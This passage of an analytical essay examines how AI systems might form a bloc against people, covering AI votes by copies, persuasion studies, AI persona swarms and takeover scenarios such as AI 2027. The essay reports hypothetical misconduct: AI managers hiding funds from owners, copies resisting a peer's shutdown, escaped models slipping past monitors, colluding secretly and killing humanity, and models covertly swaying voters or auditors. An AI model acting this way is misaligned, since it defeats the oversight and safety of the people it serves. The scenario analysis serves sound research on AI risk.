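These cases suggest that confiscation is easiest to confine to one group when that group has few dealings with everyone else. The Portuguese merchants were part of a network of credit, so their losses spread to other people. Similarly, an AI system might hold a mortgage on a person's house, rent its computers from a human pension fund and own shares in a company alongside people. If AI systems confiscated all human property, they would have to decide what happened to every such arrangement, and some AI systems would lose money. They would have far less to lose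 if they traded mostly with one another and owned their own data centres.

Assadi likewise thinks expropriation is most likely if a separate and extremely powerful society of AI systems suddenly encounters human society, and less likely if many different AI systems gradually join organisations that include people.

Shared contracts make confiscation more expensive, but they don't rule it out. The Inquisition lasted for more than two centuries despite the damage it did to Portuguese trade. AI systems that could reliably inspect one another's intentions might also find it easier to agree in advance where confiscation would stop.

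### Losing economic weight without a bloc

People could lose most of their economic power without anyone confiscating anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if AI systems have no common interest and don't make decisions together. Jan Kulveit is the researcher who doubted that AI systems with different owners could easily trust each other.

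The process begins with ordinary business decisions. One firm replaces some of its workers with AI to save money, and its competitors have to do the same. As AI becomes better at management, firms that wait for a person to approve each decision fall behind. Wages make up a smaller share of the economy, so most people have less to spend and companies have less reason to provide what those people want.

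Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy and the state serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy things and take part in government. As AI makes human participation less necessary, people lose influence even if they keep the same legal rights.

Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, even though they could be richer than they are today. In absolute disempowerment, they also become less able to get what they need. Either could happen if AI systems did the work and controlled the capital, even if none of them spent it on a goal of its own. For example, an AI manager might reinvest all its firm's profits simply because its task is to make the firm grow.

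Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up this process. They reply that without A-corps, the returns from automation may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might discourage work less than taxes on people do, because AI systems may have no use for leisure. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors or limit the size of A-corps that had not proved trustworthy. This reply depends on voters keeping their influence over government, which Kulveit and colleagues don't think we can take for granted.

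Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In these scenarios, every feedback loop makes the situation worse, and people drift towards catastrophe without organising against it. He argues that people have influenced how earlier technologies developed and whether society adopted them. The criticism is fair, particularly for the early stages, when firms still need workers and a strike can hurt them. Resistance would be harder later. It would also be hard to know whom to resist, since there would be no AI side to bargain with and each firm could blame its competitors.

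Many economic statistics would look the same whether people were losing influence gradually or an AI bloc was forming. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, and how much they spend without supervision. All three would probably rise in both cases. More useful evidence would come from what the money bought and whether owners could get it back:

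| Observation | Gradual disempowerment | AI bloc |
|---|---|---|
| AI managers spend money without supervision | They buy what helps their own firm | Some of the money goes to a shared AI goal that doesn't benefit the owners |
| An owner demands an unexpected dividend | The AI manager pays | The AI manager hides the money, stalls or refuses |
| A rival firm's AI system is about to be shut down | The other AI managers try to win its customers | They help keep it running, even at their owners' expense |

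No single incident would show that a bloc existed. Human managers also sometimes resist paying dividends, because they would rather run a larger company. Firms with human managers also collude when it raises their profits. An AI manager that hid money might be misaligned without having any allies. The evidence would be stronger if AI systems from several developers, working for different owners, did the same thing and the owners lost by it.

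Regulators could test whether AI-run firms would refuse to pay their owners by ordering surprise payments, much as auditors make surprise cash counts. But a capable system that planned to refuse later might make every payment for as long as refusing could get it shut down.

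## How AI systems could become a political force

The law determines who may own property, so AI systems with political power could change the rules that make them somebody's property. They could get that power formally, by voting, holding office or running a state, or informally, by influencing what people believe and how they vote. No country lets AI systems vote. AI systems already have informal influence, but a person or company normally decides its purpose.

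### Copies at the ballot box

Democracies can give every adult an equal vote partly because nobody can produce adults on demand. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider how "digital minds" could change that. These are machines with conscious experience, desires and the ability to make their own decisions, and they might matter morally as much as people do. If so, democratic principles would entitle them to vote. Their numbers could grow until hardware ran short, so they might soon be an enormous majority of voters and control welfare payments and the property system.

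This argument applies even if digital minds aren't hostile and don't break any rules, but it depends on their having a moral claim to equal treatment, which nobody has established for any existing AI system.

Suppose a country has one million human voters, and a company there runs one AI model as ten million copies. Everything then depends on what the law counts:

| One vote for each | Human votes | AI votes | AI share |
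|---|---|---|---|
| Person and copy | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 90.9% |
| Person and model | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| Person, including any who own AI | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0% |

If every copy of an AI system could vote, enough copies voting together could outvote all humans. Far fewer could decide a close election. If a million people split 52% to 48%, for example, 40,001 copies could reverse the result. If each copy cost $3 an hour to run and needed only an hour to vote, those votes would cost about $120,000. By comparison, the super PAC Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing a single candidate, Alex Bores.

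A rule that copies must run for a year before they can vote would raise the price of the votes to about $1 billion. But copies that did useful work during the year could earn back what they cost to run, and a company that already ran millions of copies for its customers would get the votes at no extra cost.

Under the second rule, the model's single vote would matter only if the humans tied. The company could get around this by registering 40,001 slightly retrained versions as separate models. The third rule is closest to current law. The company's owners vote as citizens, and neither the company nor its AI systems vote.

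If ten million copies of an AI system could vote, they would vote as a bloc if they shared an impersonal goal, or wanted the same general protection, and put it ahead of their owner's instructions. If they voted as the company that owned them instructed, the company would rule the country. If each copy cared only about its own survival, the copies might support rival candidates who promised the same hardware to different copies.

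If the copies did have a common interest, an election would make it much easier for them to act on it. Unlike a strike, voting requires almost nothing of a copy, and the state organises the count. A secret ballot would also stop the owner from finding out which copies to punish.

### Ways to limit the copies' votes

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman list tentative claims that they are not ready to endorse. One is that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the principle of "one person, one vote" or regulate the production of such minds.

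Shulman and Bostrom judge whether a restriction would be fair by asking whether we would accept it for people with the same abilities. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit how often they did it. Limiting the copying of digital minds may therefore be acceptable too. The limit could be a quota, or a bond that pays for the new mind's needs.

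Requiring a bond for each AI copy would protect the welfare budget better than it would protect elections, because a rich company could pay for ten million copies and still get ten million voters. A quota on copies would limit the number directly but would be hard to enforce. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to govern what happens on any hardware that can run a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They suggest that an AI inspector could search a machine, report any crime and then erase its memory of everything else. People would still have to trust whoever built the inspector, although publishing its code would help.

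Bostrom and Shulman also suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. This would remove much of the reason to make them. But it would penalise the copies for their maker's actions, and it would not limit the power of a majority that a company had created legally.

Another remedy is to make the creator of a copy share a vote with it. If one citizen made ten million copies of herself, she and each copy would have about one ten-millionth of a vote. The total would still be one million, so nobody could win an election by copying. Shulman and Bostrom raise no objection to this rule, but it has several problems:

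- A copy that had lived its own life for thirty years would still have almost no say.
- A company has no vote to share with the models it creates.
- Someone who stole a digital citizen's file and ran it a million times could wipe out her vote, unless the law ignored the stolen copies.

A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, considers the same problem for "ems", digital emulations of human brains. One contributor argues that giving every copy a vote would lead either to severe limits on legal copying or to a huge majority of copies without votes. The contributor also doubts that democracy suits ems at all, arguing that equal rights make sense for humans because their needs and abilities are fairly similar, while those of ems could vary far more.

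Developers could try to create a digital majority that wants to protect people, instead of limiting that majority. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could become so productive that people would be very rich even with 0.01% of all resources. An agreement to reserve such a share for people would be hard to keep in force when people are heavily outnumbered, but it would be easier if the digital majority sincerely supported it.

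Shulman and Bostrom worry that designing digital minds to support the existing social order amounts to manufacturing consent. Many people would object if parents genetically engineered their children to support that order. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. They also think a digital mind could accept such a preference without the guilt or inner conflict a person might feel.

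The practical objection seems more serious. The remedy works only if developers can give a model the goals they intend, which they can't yet do reliably. A company that learned to do this could also produce ten million AI voters loyal to itself.

Finally, the law could favour humans, much as states favour their own citizens over foreigners who may be poorer. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether such a law would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. One possible defence is that we owe more to members of our own community, but this might not exclude AI systems, because a person may have closer ties to an AI assistant or adviser than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

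*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises some of Bostrom and Shulman's propositions as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as though the two were updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for beings that its concepts don't fit. The criticism is fair for most of these voting rules. Even vote-sharing, which makes the number of copies irrelevant, requires an identifiable creator whose vote the copies can share. None of the rules determines whether ten million copies that start out identical and then diverge count as one citizen or ten million.

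### Citizenship or a state of their own

Goldstein would consider giving AI systems political rights to prevent war. Goldstein's argument relies on the democratic peace, the thesis that democracies almost never go to war with one another. Some scholars extend this thesis to civil wars. If it also applies to AI systems, people would be safer with those systems living under democratic institutions. AI systems could become citizens of existing democracies, or people could help them found a democratic state of their own.

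The two options would have opposite effects on the formation of an AI bloc. Goldstein wants AI citizens to have a strong national identity so that they identify with existing states rather than a new AI government. An AI system that thought of itself as French might side with French people against a Brazilian AI. A separate state would, by design, meet most of the conditions for a bloc, because it would give AI systems a government, a treasury and recognition from other countries.

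One advantage of giving AI systems a separate state rather than citizenship is that they could not outvote people, who would have their own governments. Copying would still be a problem inside the AI state, where the model with the most copies could dominate the rest.

Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a physical territory, such as Antarctica. Each side would then know where the other's land began, which might keep a war confined to the border. He notes that many of the computers AI systems run on may now be inside human cities. Moving them to Antarctica would be expensive, and the new state would depend on people for chips and spare parts, at least at first. That might make people feel safer, but it would also give AI systems a reason to doubt their independence.

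Human democracies have rarely fought wars with each other, a pattern called the democratic peace, and scholars disagree about its cause. One common explanation is that voters dislike wars because they pay for them and may die in them. AI voters who could restore themselves from a backup would have less to fear. Other explanations are that democracies share values or can make believable promises, but it is unclear whether a democracy of AI systems would keep the peace for those reasons.

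### Economic rights without the vote

Whether AI systems need the vote depends partly on whether they could keep property without it. Salib and Goldstein, who want AI systems to have private-law rights, consider two views of political rights. The first is that politics is mostly about dividing public money between groups. Votes would then give AI systems a larger share at others' expense, which would do little to promote peace. The second is that political rights protect all other rights. Without votes, AI systems could do nothing if a human government left them their property rights in name but taxed away everything they earned.

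Salib and Goldstein respond that many people and companies already have secure economic rights without the vote. American courts enforce the contracts of immigrants and foreign companies, although non-citizens can't vote in federal elections. Few governments tax either group enough to make its rights worthless, because such taxes would destroy the trade that made the rights worth granting. Salib and Goldstein therefore make no strong prediction about whether political rights for AI systems would make people safer.

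The comparison with foreigners is encouraging, but AI systems lack some of the protections foreigners have. A foreign company can usually call on its own government for help, and an immigrant who faces ruinous taxes can often go home, but an AI system has no other country to go to. Governments also have more reason to respect the rights of traders they can't easily replace, and they might expect to replace an AI system with a newer model that owned no property.

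Salib and Goldstein are more confident that AI systems should not have three particular rights. They judge these rights only by their effect on human safety, but acknowledge that the welfare of AI systems may one day matter morally too.

First, they oppose giving AI systems a right to improve themselves, because a system might become much more capable very quickly, and people who expected this would have less reason to keep their promises to it. Second, they oppose comprehensive privacy rights, because an AI system could use secrecy to develop dangerous abilities, and because wars are more likely when each side has to guess how strong the other is. Third, they oppose a right to reproduce, because AI systems are so easy to copy that they could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude. Large numbers of coordinated copies might then gain more from conflict than from trade.

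Denying AI systems a right to reproduce would not solve the voting problem by itself. The company made the ten million copies in the example, so a limit that applied only to what AI systems did on their own initiative would not stop it from making more.

The lack of privacy also makes it harder to give AI systems a meaningful vote. If inspectors could examine a model closely enough to predict how it would vote, its ballot would not really be secret. An owner with the same information could retrain the model to vote differently. AI citizens might therefore need some protection from their owners even if the state could inspect them.

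### What the law says now

Brensing (2026) reports in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that the law treats AI systems as tools almost everywhere. International guidelines, the EU's AI Act and China's ethical norms for AI do the same. The best-known test cases concern DABUS, an AI system that its supporters named as the inventor on patent applications. Authorities in Australia, Britain, the United States, the EU and Switzerland rejected the applications, ruling that only a human can be an inventor.

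Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it, and its list also includes land, bodies of water, plants and the weather. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as concerned about campaigns to give rights to rivers and lakes as they were about AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, covers only AI. It would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from legal personhood, owning property, managing companies and marrying.

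Very little has moved in the other direction. South Africa granted a patent that named DABUS as the inventor in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether applications meet the legal tests for an invention. Brensing, who runs a project that campaigns for AI rights, is developing a pilot scheme that would use limited companies in the EU. An AI system would operate through a company owned by a human-controlled holding company. The people in charge could end the arrangement, so the AI system would not have resources of its own in the sense that a bloc requires.

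Legal personhood and the right to vote are separate. Companies are legal persons but can't vote, and a state could in principle let AI systems vote on some matters without making them legal persons. Laws against AI personhood therefore make AI property rights less likely but don't settle whether AI systems may take part in politics. Even under such laws, an AI system could influence elections through a company. American companies may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, so an AI manager that controlled a company's budget could pay for political campaigns until the owners noticed and stopped it.

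### How persuasive AI systems are

If AI systems could change voters' minds, they could affect elections without spending a company's money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

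The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

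| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

No individual person was more persuasive than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

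The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage might therefore be smaller in spoken conversation, where long replies take time to say.

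These figures are not election forecasts. A 13-point rise in average agreement does not mean that 13% of voters switch sides. The participants had also agreed to have a conversation, unlike most voters who receive a political message. If both sides of a campaign use AI, much of the effect may cancel out. The greater danger is probably unequal access, since a side with much better models could win arguments it would otherwise lose.

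In these experiments, people chose the proposals and told the AI which side to argue. An AI system that argues equally well for higher and lower taxes has no political programme of its own. Its skill gives more power to whoever instructs it, which for now is almost always a person.

### Coordinated personas

A single operator could also use AI to make a view seem more popular than it is. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI agents that join online communities, imitate their members and work together to create a false impression of agreement. *Science* published a policy paper on the subject in January 2026.

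Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated slogans, which made them fairly easy to recognise. *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, the University of British Columbia's summary of the *Science* paper, explains that one operator could now run thousands of personas that talk like local people. The personas could test millions of small variations of a message to find the most persuasive one, and keep their stories consistent across accounts. A person might give more weight to a view shared by forty apparent neighbours than to a clever argument from a stranger.

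*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with Africa, adds that operators could build each persona from a mix of cultural and political cues, so that members of a community would take it for one of their own. The personas could answer criticism and build credibility over time. A swarm could also mislead people without making false claims, by making a true or reasonable opinion look far more widespread than it was.

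Full-scale swarms were theoretical when UBC published its summary, and the October 2026 paper on Africa still presents them as a plausible scenario. The early warning signs are human campaigns that use AI. UBC mentions deepfakes and fake news outlets that influenced election debates in the United States, Taiwan, Indonesia and India, and monitoring groups have reported pro-Kremlin networks that publish large amounts of text in the hope that future AI models will learn from it.

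Swarms might also cause harm by making people suspicious of everyone they don't know. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a UBC computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, expects this to help celebrities and make it harder for grassroots movements to be heard. An AI bloc that wanted public support would face the same suspicion, and so would people who campaigned for it.

An operator could use a swarm of AI agents to simulate an AI bloc. On Moltbook, one agent produced thousands of posts calling on AI agents to unite. In a more convincing version, ten thousand agents with different personalities might demand the same rights. Outsiders might then treat AI systems as a bloc, even though one person wrote the demands.

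### Influence without a human operator

For any of this to benefit an AI bloc, AI systems would need a political aim that no operator had given them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves without an operator, but they had no reason to keep their common purpose after the test. A political campaign would need an aim that stayed the same across tasks and users, such as passing a law against deleting models.

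AI systems seeking rights might not need to run a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that these conversations can change their views. If every copy of a popular model slightly favoured rights for AI systems, the copies could affect public opinion without communicating with each other. They would share an interest but have no way of making decisions together, so they would not be a bloc. Their influence could still help create the laws that a bloc would need.

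Competition between developers could also limit AI systems' political influence. If one company's model favoured AI rights and another's opposed them, their effects would partly cancel out. For their influence to add up, several models would have to favour the same position, either because they were trained similarly or because their copies had found some way to agree.

Operators would also have to miss or tolerate the bias. A party that uses AI canvassers watches its polls and can switch models if the results are poor, but it would be less likely to notice a bias on an issue it didn't care about. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that misaligned systems might persuade the people who check them. Auditors are far fewer than voters, but winning them over could matter more.

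Personas would also need resources, including accounts, computing power and often money for advertising. An operator who pays for these can end the campaign. Agents that earned their own money or ran on stolen machines could continue without an operator, at least until somebody shut them down.

Researchers could look for a bias towards AI interests by adapting the persuasion experiments. They would ask models from several developers, and human debaters, to argue for and against a law that restricts AI. If the models' lead over the debaters was smaller when arguing for the law than against it, the models might be holding back. However, a company could have trained its model to oppose rules that would cost it money. A better test would use a law that helped AI systems at their developers' expense, such as a ban on deleting old models. If models from rival companies all argued unusually well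 for that law, it would be unlikely that the companies had trained them to do so.

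## Alliances between people and AI systems

A campaign for AI rights would probably have people and AI systems on both sides. Some voters would support it, and companies that opposed it could use their own models to argue against it. If most conflicts over AI were like this, humans and AI systems would not form two opposing blocs. Matthew Barnett expects something similar because he doubts that being an AI will determine which side a system is on.

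### Cross-cutting divisions

In political science, a cross-cutting division is a conflict that splits the members of each of two opposing groups, so that neither group acts as one. In *Political Man* (1960), the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that democracies are more stable when people belong to several groups with different politics. A Catholic factory worker may side with other workers on wages and with Catholic employers on schools. He has allies among both workers and employers, so he has little reason to want either group destroyed.

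Switzerland's German and French speakers have both long included Catholics and Protestants. These religious divisions made a war between the language groups unlikely, but they didn't prevent a civil war. In 1847, an alliance of Catholic cantons fought the rest of the country, and each language group had members on both sides. Alliances that include both people and AI systems could likewise prevent a war between humans and AI systems but still fight each other.

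Rivalry between owners could divide AI systems as religion divided each of the Swiss language groups. But an AI system's loyalty to its owner comes from training and instructions, so it may be much shallower than a person's religion. If AI systems obey only because their owners can shut them down, that rivalry will stop dividing them once the owners lose this power. Divisions can also reinforce each other. The law already treats all AI systems as property. If they also traded mainly with one another, and people blamed them for unemployment, all of these divisions would set humans against AI systems.

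### AI systems that fight for their owners

If AI systems stay loyal, conflicts are between rival groups of people, each with AI on its side. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* includes a story about such a conflict between robotics companies and governments. By 2029, the companies' robots can mine and manufacture enough to build more robots. Some employees come to trust their company more than the state to protect them. Those who disagree resign, leaving the remaining workforce more hostile.

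In one scenario, a company destroys foreign spy drones over its site and then attacks drone facilities in the country that sent them. Its own government tries to control it and eventually uses military force, which alarms robotics companies everywhere and leads to several civil wars. A company that has secretly made a vaccine for its staff then releases a pathogen that kills most people. Humans make all the important decisions, and the robots stay loyal throughout. Their loyalty keeps an AI bloc from forming, but the catastrophe still happens.

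The story also shows how a shared threat can weaken a cross-cutting division. The robotics companies compete, but they develop a sense of comradeship once they all fear the state. Something similar could happen to AI systems with rival owners if a government threatened all of them.

A disloyal AI system might still want human allies. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, American intelligence agencies make plans for an AI that "goes rogue". They worry most that it would escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection.

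### People who side with AI systems

People might side with AI systems because they expect to benefit. In the *Taxonomy* story about two AI rulers, one starts as a program that makes posts for a social media company. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company, who copies a more general AI for it. The two systems then take over the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of people accept them as a government because they would rather ally with a rising power than oppose it, and the systems help this minority win a war.

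Governments could make the same choice. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the United States shuts down a misaligned model called Agent-4. Copies that have already escaped publish the model's weights and write to the leaders of several dozen countries. They claim that Washington shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American dominance, and warn that the United States will soon have an AI that makes every other country a client state. The United States offers a share of its computing power to countries that accept inspections, but more than a dozen refuse and start using Agent-4. Their leaders could do this without sympathising with AI systems or trusting them, as long as they feared the United States more.

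Other people might side with AI systems on principle. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who told an audience in Shanghai that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. Many more people think that some AI systems may one day deserve legal protection.

Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports a September 2025 survey of 353 Americans who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. Of these, 38% said some very advanced AI systems should have limited rights, 34% said no AI should have any, 8% said advanced systems should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, and 20% were unsure. The margin of error was 6.8 points, so the survey can't show which of the two largest groups is bigger.

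These respondents are unusual, as Pew Research Center (2026) found that only one in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support. If 8% of that tenth favoured human-like rights, they would make up less than 1% of all adults, though people who don't use chatbots this way may also support such rights. Supporting limited rights is also far from siding with AI systems in a conflict.

Sentience Institute, which regularly surveys American attitudes to AI, found that 62% of respondents in 2023 supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. A person could consistently support such a ban and also want the law to protect any sentient AI that existed.

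The philosopher Jonathan Birch warned in 2024 of "social ruptures" between people who believe AI systems are sentient and people who don't, each group thinking the other is making a terrible mistake. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that many people would come to believe AI systems were conscious when they only seemed to be, and would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He expected this to divide societies that were already polarised over identity and rights.

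Birch and Suleyman describe a conflict among people about AI, which could happen even if the AI systems did nothing. Such a conflict would make a human bloc less likely, because a government that wanted to unite its citizens against AI systems would have to win over those who saw the systems as victims.

People within the same party already disagree about regulating AI. In a survey in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. A politician who campaigned against regulation would therefore disagree with about half of Republicans.

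### AI systems attached to particular people

An AI system could also side with people because it is attached to some of them. In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes building AI systems that have long, private histories with particular people, so that each system has its own reason to protect them. He calls this "identity engineering".

The proposal rests on a theory of self-interest. Hendrycks treats an agent's identity as a pattern of information, made up of things such as memories, skills and values, which other beings can partly share. The agent then values an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing (w), weighted by how much of its pattern they carry (c):

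S = Σ c × w

In a simplified version of the formula, everyone who holds a piece of information shares the credit for it equally, so a private memory creates a strong bond between two individuals and common knowledge creates almost none.

Suppose 40% of an AI system's pattern is private history that it shares only with its user, Maria. The other 60% comes from training that it has in common with a million other models and with no people. The formula gives these weights:

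| Who | Weight |
|---|---|
| The AI system itself | 0.20 |
| Maria | 0.20 |
| Any one of the other models | 0.0000006 |
| The other million models together | 0.60 |

The system cares about Maria almost exactly as much as it cares about itself, and next to nothing about any other single model. If one model threatened her, the system would defend her. But the other models have a combined weight of 0.60, three times hers, so if everyone's wellbeing is equal and the system must choose between Maria and all of them, it should choose the models. Maria would outweigh them only if private history made up more than two-thirds of the pattern. Producing more models would not raise their combined weight, because the same 0.60 would be divided among more of them.

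Copying the system would weaken the bond. If ten copies held the history with Maria, her weight would fall to 0.04, while the copies' combined weight would be 0.36. Her weight would nearly vanish if the developer trained every model on her conversations. Hendrycks therefore treats privacy as a safety measure, and considers it dangerous for one very powerful model to serve hundreds of millions of people in much the same way.

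Hendrycks argues that if enough people had such companions, an attack on humanity would threaten something that many AI systems regarded as part of themselves. Rival systems would then unite to defend people, which he calls "distributed self-defense". This is plausible for an attack on everyone, but an attack on people without AI companions would provoke much less resistance. A companion might also accept a deal that spared its own user.

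All of this depends on AI systems having values that roughly match the formula. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable systems will have such values, and cites the peer-preservation experiments as an early sign. The results fit attachment to individuals better than loyalty to AI systems. But the models' histories with their partners were a few paragraphs in a prompt, so the experiments provide little evidence about bonds that form over years.

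### AI systems that settle with each other

Mixed alliances could collapse if AI systems on opposite sides made peace with each other at the expense of their human allies. *AI 2027* has the best-known story of this kind. It has two endings, and the agreement between the AI systems comes in the one where the United States and China keep racing. Each step requires something to be true:

| What happens | What it requires |
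|---|---|
| An American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its model Agent-4 is working against it. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. | Fear of a Chinese rival two months behind outweighs the warnings. |
| About 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work as one. | The copies share goals and don't compete for power. |
| Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. | It can give a successor the goals it intends, which people can't do reliably, and its monitors fail to stop it. |
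| The Chinese model DeepCent-2 agrees with Agent-5 that they will support each other against people. | DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, and neither government discovers the agreement. |
| Each model persuades its own side that the other is building terrifying weapons. | Leaders depend on advice they can't check. |
| The models propose a treaty that replaces both of them with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. | People can confirm that Consensus-1 is running, but can't tell what it wants. |
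| Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. | It has no concern for people and no longer needs them. |

If each of the seven steps had an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones had, the chance of all seven happening would be about one in five. But other routes could lead to the same result, and *AI 2027* presents this one as a guess about systems more capable than any human.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar bargain, but *AI 2027* also describes how the two models could complete the handover. Consensus-1, the new AI, gradually takes over the computers on both sides. If one side breaks the agreement when the handover is 30% complete, it has to fight Consensus-1 on 30% of its own machines as well as everything its opponent has.

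The secret agreement is probably the least certain step. DeepCent-2 is much weaker than Agent-5, so it could instead expose Agent-5 and help the Chinese government resist it. Its position would then depend on the government continuing to trust it. *AI 2027* assumes that two misaligned systems with somewhat different goals could gain more from each other than from people. The agents in the Hugging Face incident all belonged to one company, so their cooperation is little evidence that models with rival owners would cooperate.

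The AI Futures Project's later story ends differently because one of the AI systems is loyal. Agent-4 and a Chinese model, Deep-2, gain influence over several countries' armed forces, but estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They offer Elara-3, which works for the United States, a deal that gives Deep-2 half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 Earth and the remaining quarter. Although its side would probably win a war, Elara-3 accepts to avoid the deaths and the risk of losing everything.

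Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, but the other two tell their host governments only about an arms control treaty. The Americans and their allies prosper, while the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes realise too late that their AI partners have betrayed them. Daniel Kokotajlo commented that the story was a little too fast and too optimistic. He suggested that the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have broken out.

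### What happens when people are divided

Park and Tegmark use a mathematical model to study how division affects a movement's chance of winning. Both sides in the model are human. One wants to limit AI to uses that help workers rather than replace them, and the other wants no such limits. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts. One part from each side fights at a time, and each part's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. The loser gives up some ground, which its side can win back later. The conflict ends when one side has no ground left.

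Suppose the first side has m parts, the second has n parts, and the second is s times as strong overall. If x = sm/n, the first side's chance of winning is:

(1 − xᵐ) / (1 − xᵐ⁺ⁿ)

When x is exactly 1, the chance is m/(m + n). Applying the formula to people facing an AI bloc twice as strong as they are gives these chances of a human victory:

| | AI side united | AI side in 2 parts | AI side in 4 parts |
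|---|---|---|---|
| **People united** | 33% | 33% | 52% |
| **People in 2 parts** | 24% | 20% | 33% |
| **People in 4 parts** | 12% | 6% | 6% |

People do better when they are united, in every column. Dividing the AI side helps people much less reliably, because a side with more parts can also lose more before it is beaten. For the same reason, unity isn't always best against a weak opponent. If the AI side were united and only a quarter as strong as people, dividing people into two parts would raise their chance of winning from 80% to 86%. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best once the opponent is strong enough.

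They then ask whether members would pay to unite. Joining has an immediate cost, while victory brings benefits for years. In the table, two human groups facing a united AI side would raise their chance from 24% to 33% by uniting. A member would gain from joining only if victory were worth more than about ten times the cost. Park and Tegmark identify five reasons why members might refuse:

- They care too little about the future.
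- They underestimate what defeat would cost them.
- They expect to benefit if the other side wins.
- They think defeat is certain.
- They think victory is certain.

The third group includes people like Sutton and the minority that accepts the AI rulers in the *Taxonomy* story. In the model, everyone must agree before the movement can unite, so one such person can block it. Real coalitions usually go ahead without the people who refuse, so human disunity is less of an obstacle than the model suggests.

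Park and Tegmark support the model with historical cases. One is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which lasted 146 days and won the writers protections against AI. The actress and AI consultant Justine Bateman thought the film studios were wrong to fight the writers, because AI companies would eventually take the studios' business too. The case fits the model, but Park and Tegmark chose it as an illustration, so it is weak evidence that the model predicts well.

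The model also leaves out switching sides, which mixed alliances depend on. Suppose people and AI systems are both united, and a quarter of the AI side's strength moves to the human side. The two sides are then equal, and the human chance of winning rises from 33% to 50%. If a tenth of human strength moved to the AI side instead, the chance would fall only to 30%. When AI systems are much stronger than people, gaining AI allies can matter more than keeping every person on the human side.

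### When AI systems need people less

The human allies in these stories have something the AI systems need. The employee in the *Taxonomy* story has access to a rival company's model, and the governments that host Agent-4 have data centres and armies. In *AI 2027*, workers build the first robot factories, and trade with the human economy lets the robot economy grow faster than it could alone.

Human allies lose their value once AI systems can supply what those allies provide. The rulers in the *Taxonomy* story give the surviving humans pleasant lives while secretly building an economy that doesn't need people, then use them as raw material, so supporting the winning side only delays their deaths. An alliance based on mutual advantage is therefore likely to weaken as AI systems become more capable, unless people keep control of something hard to replace.

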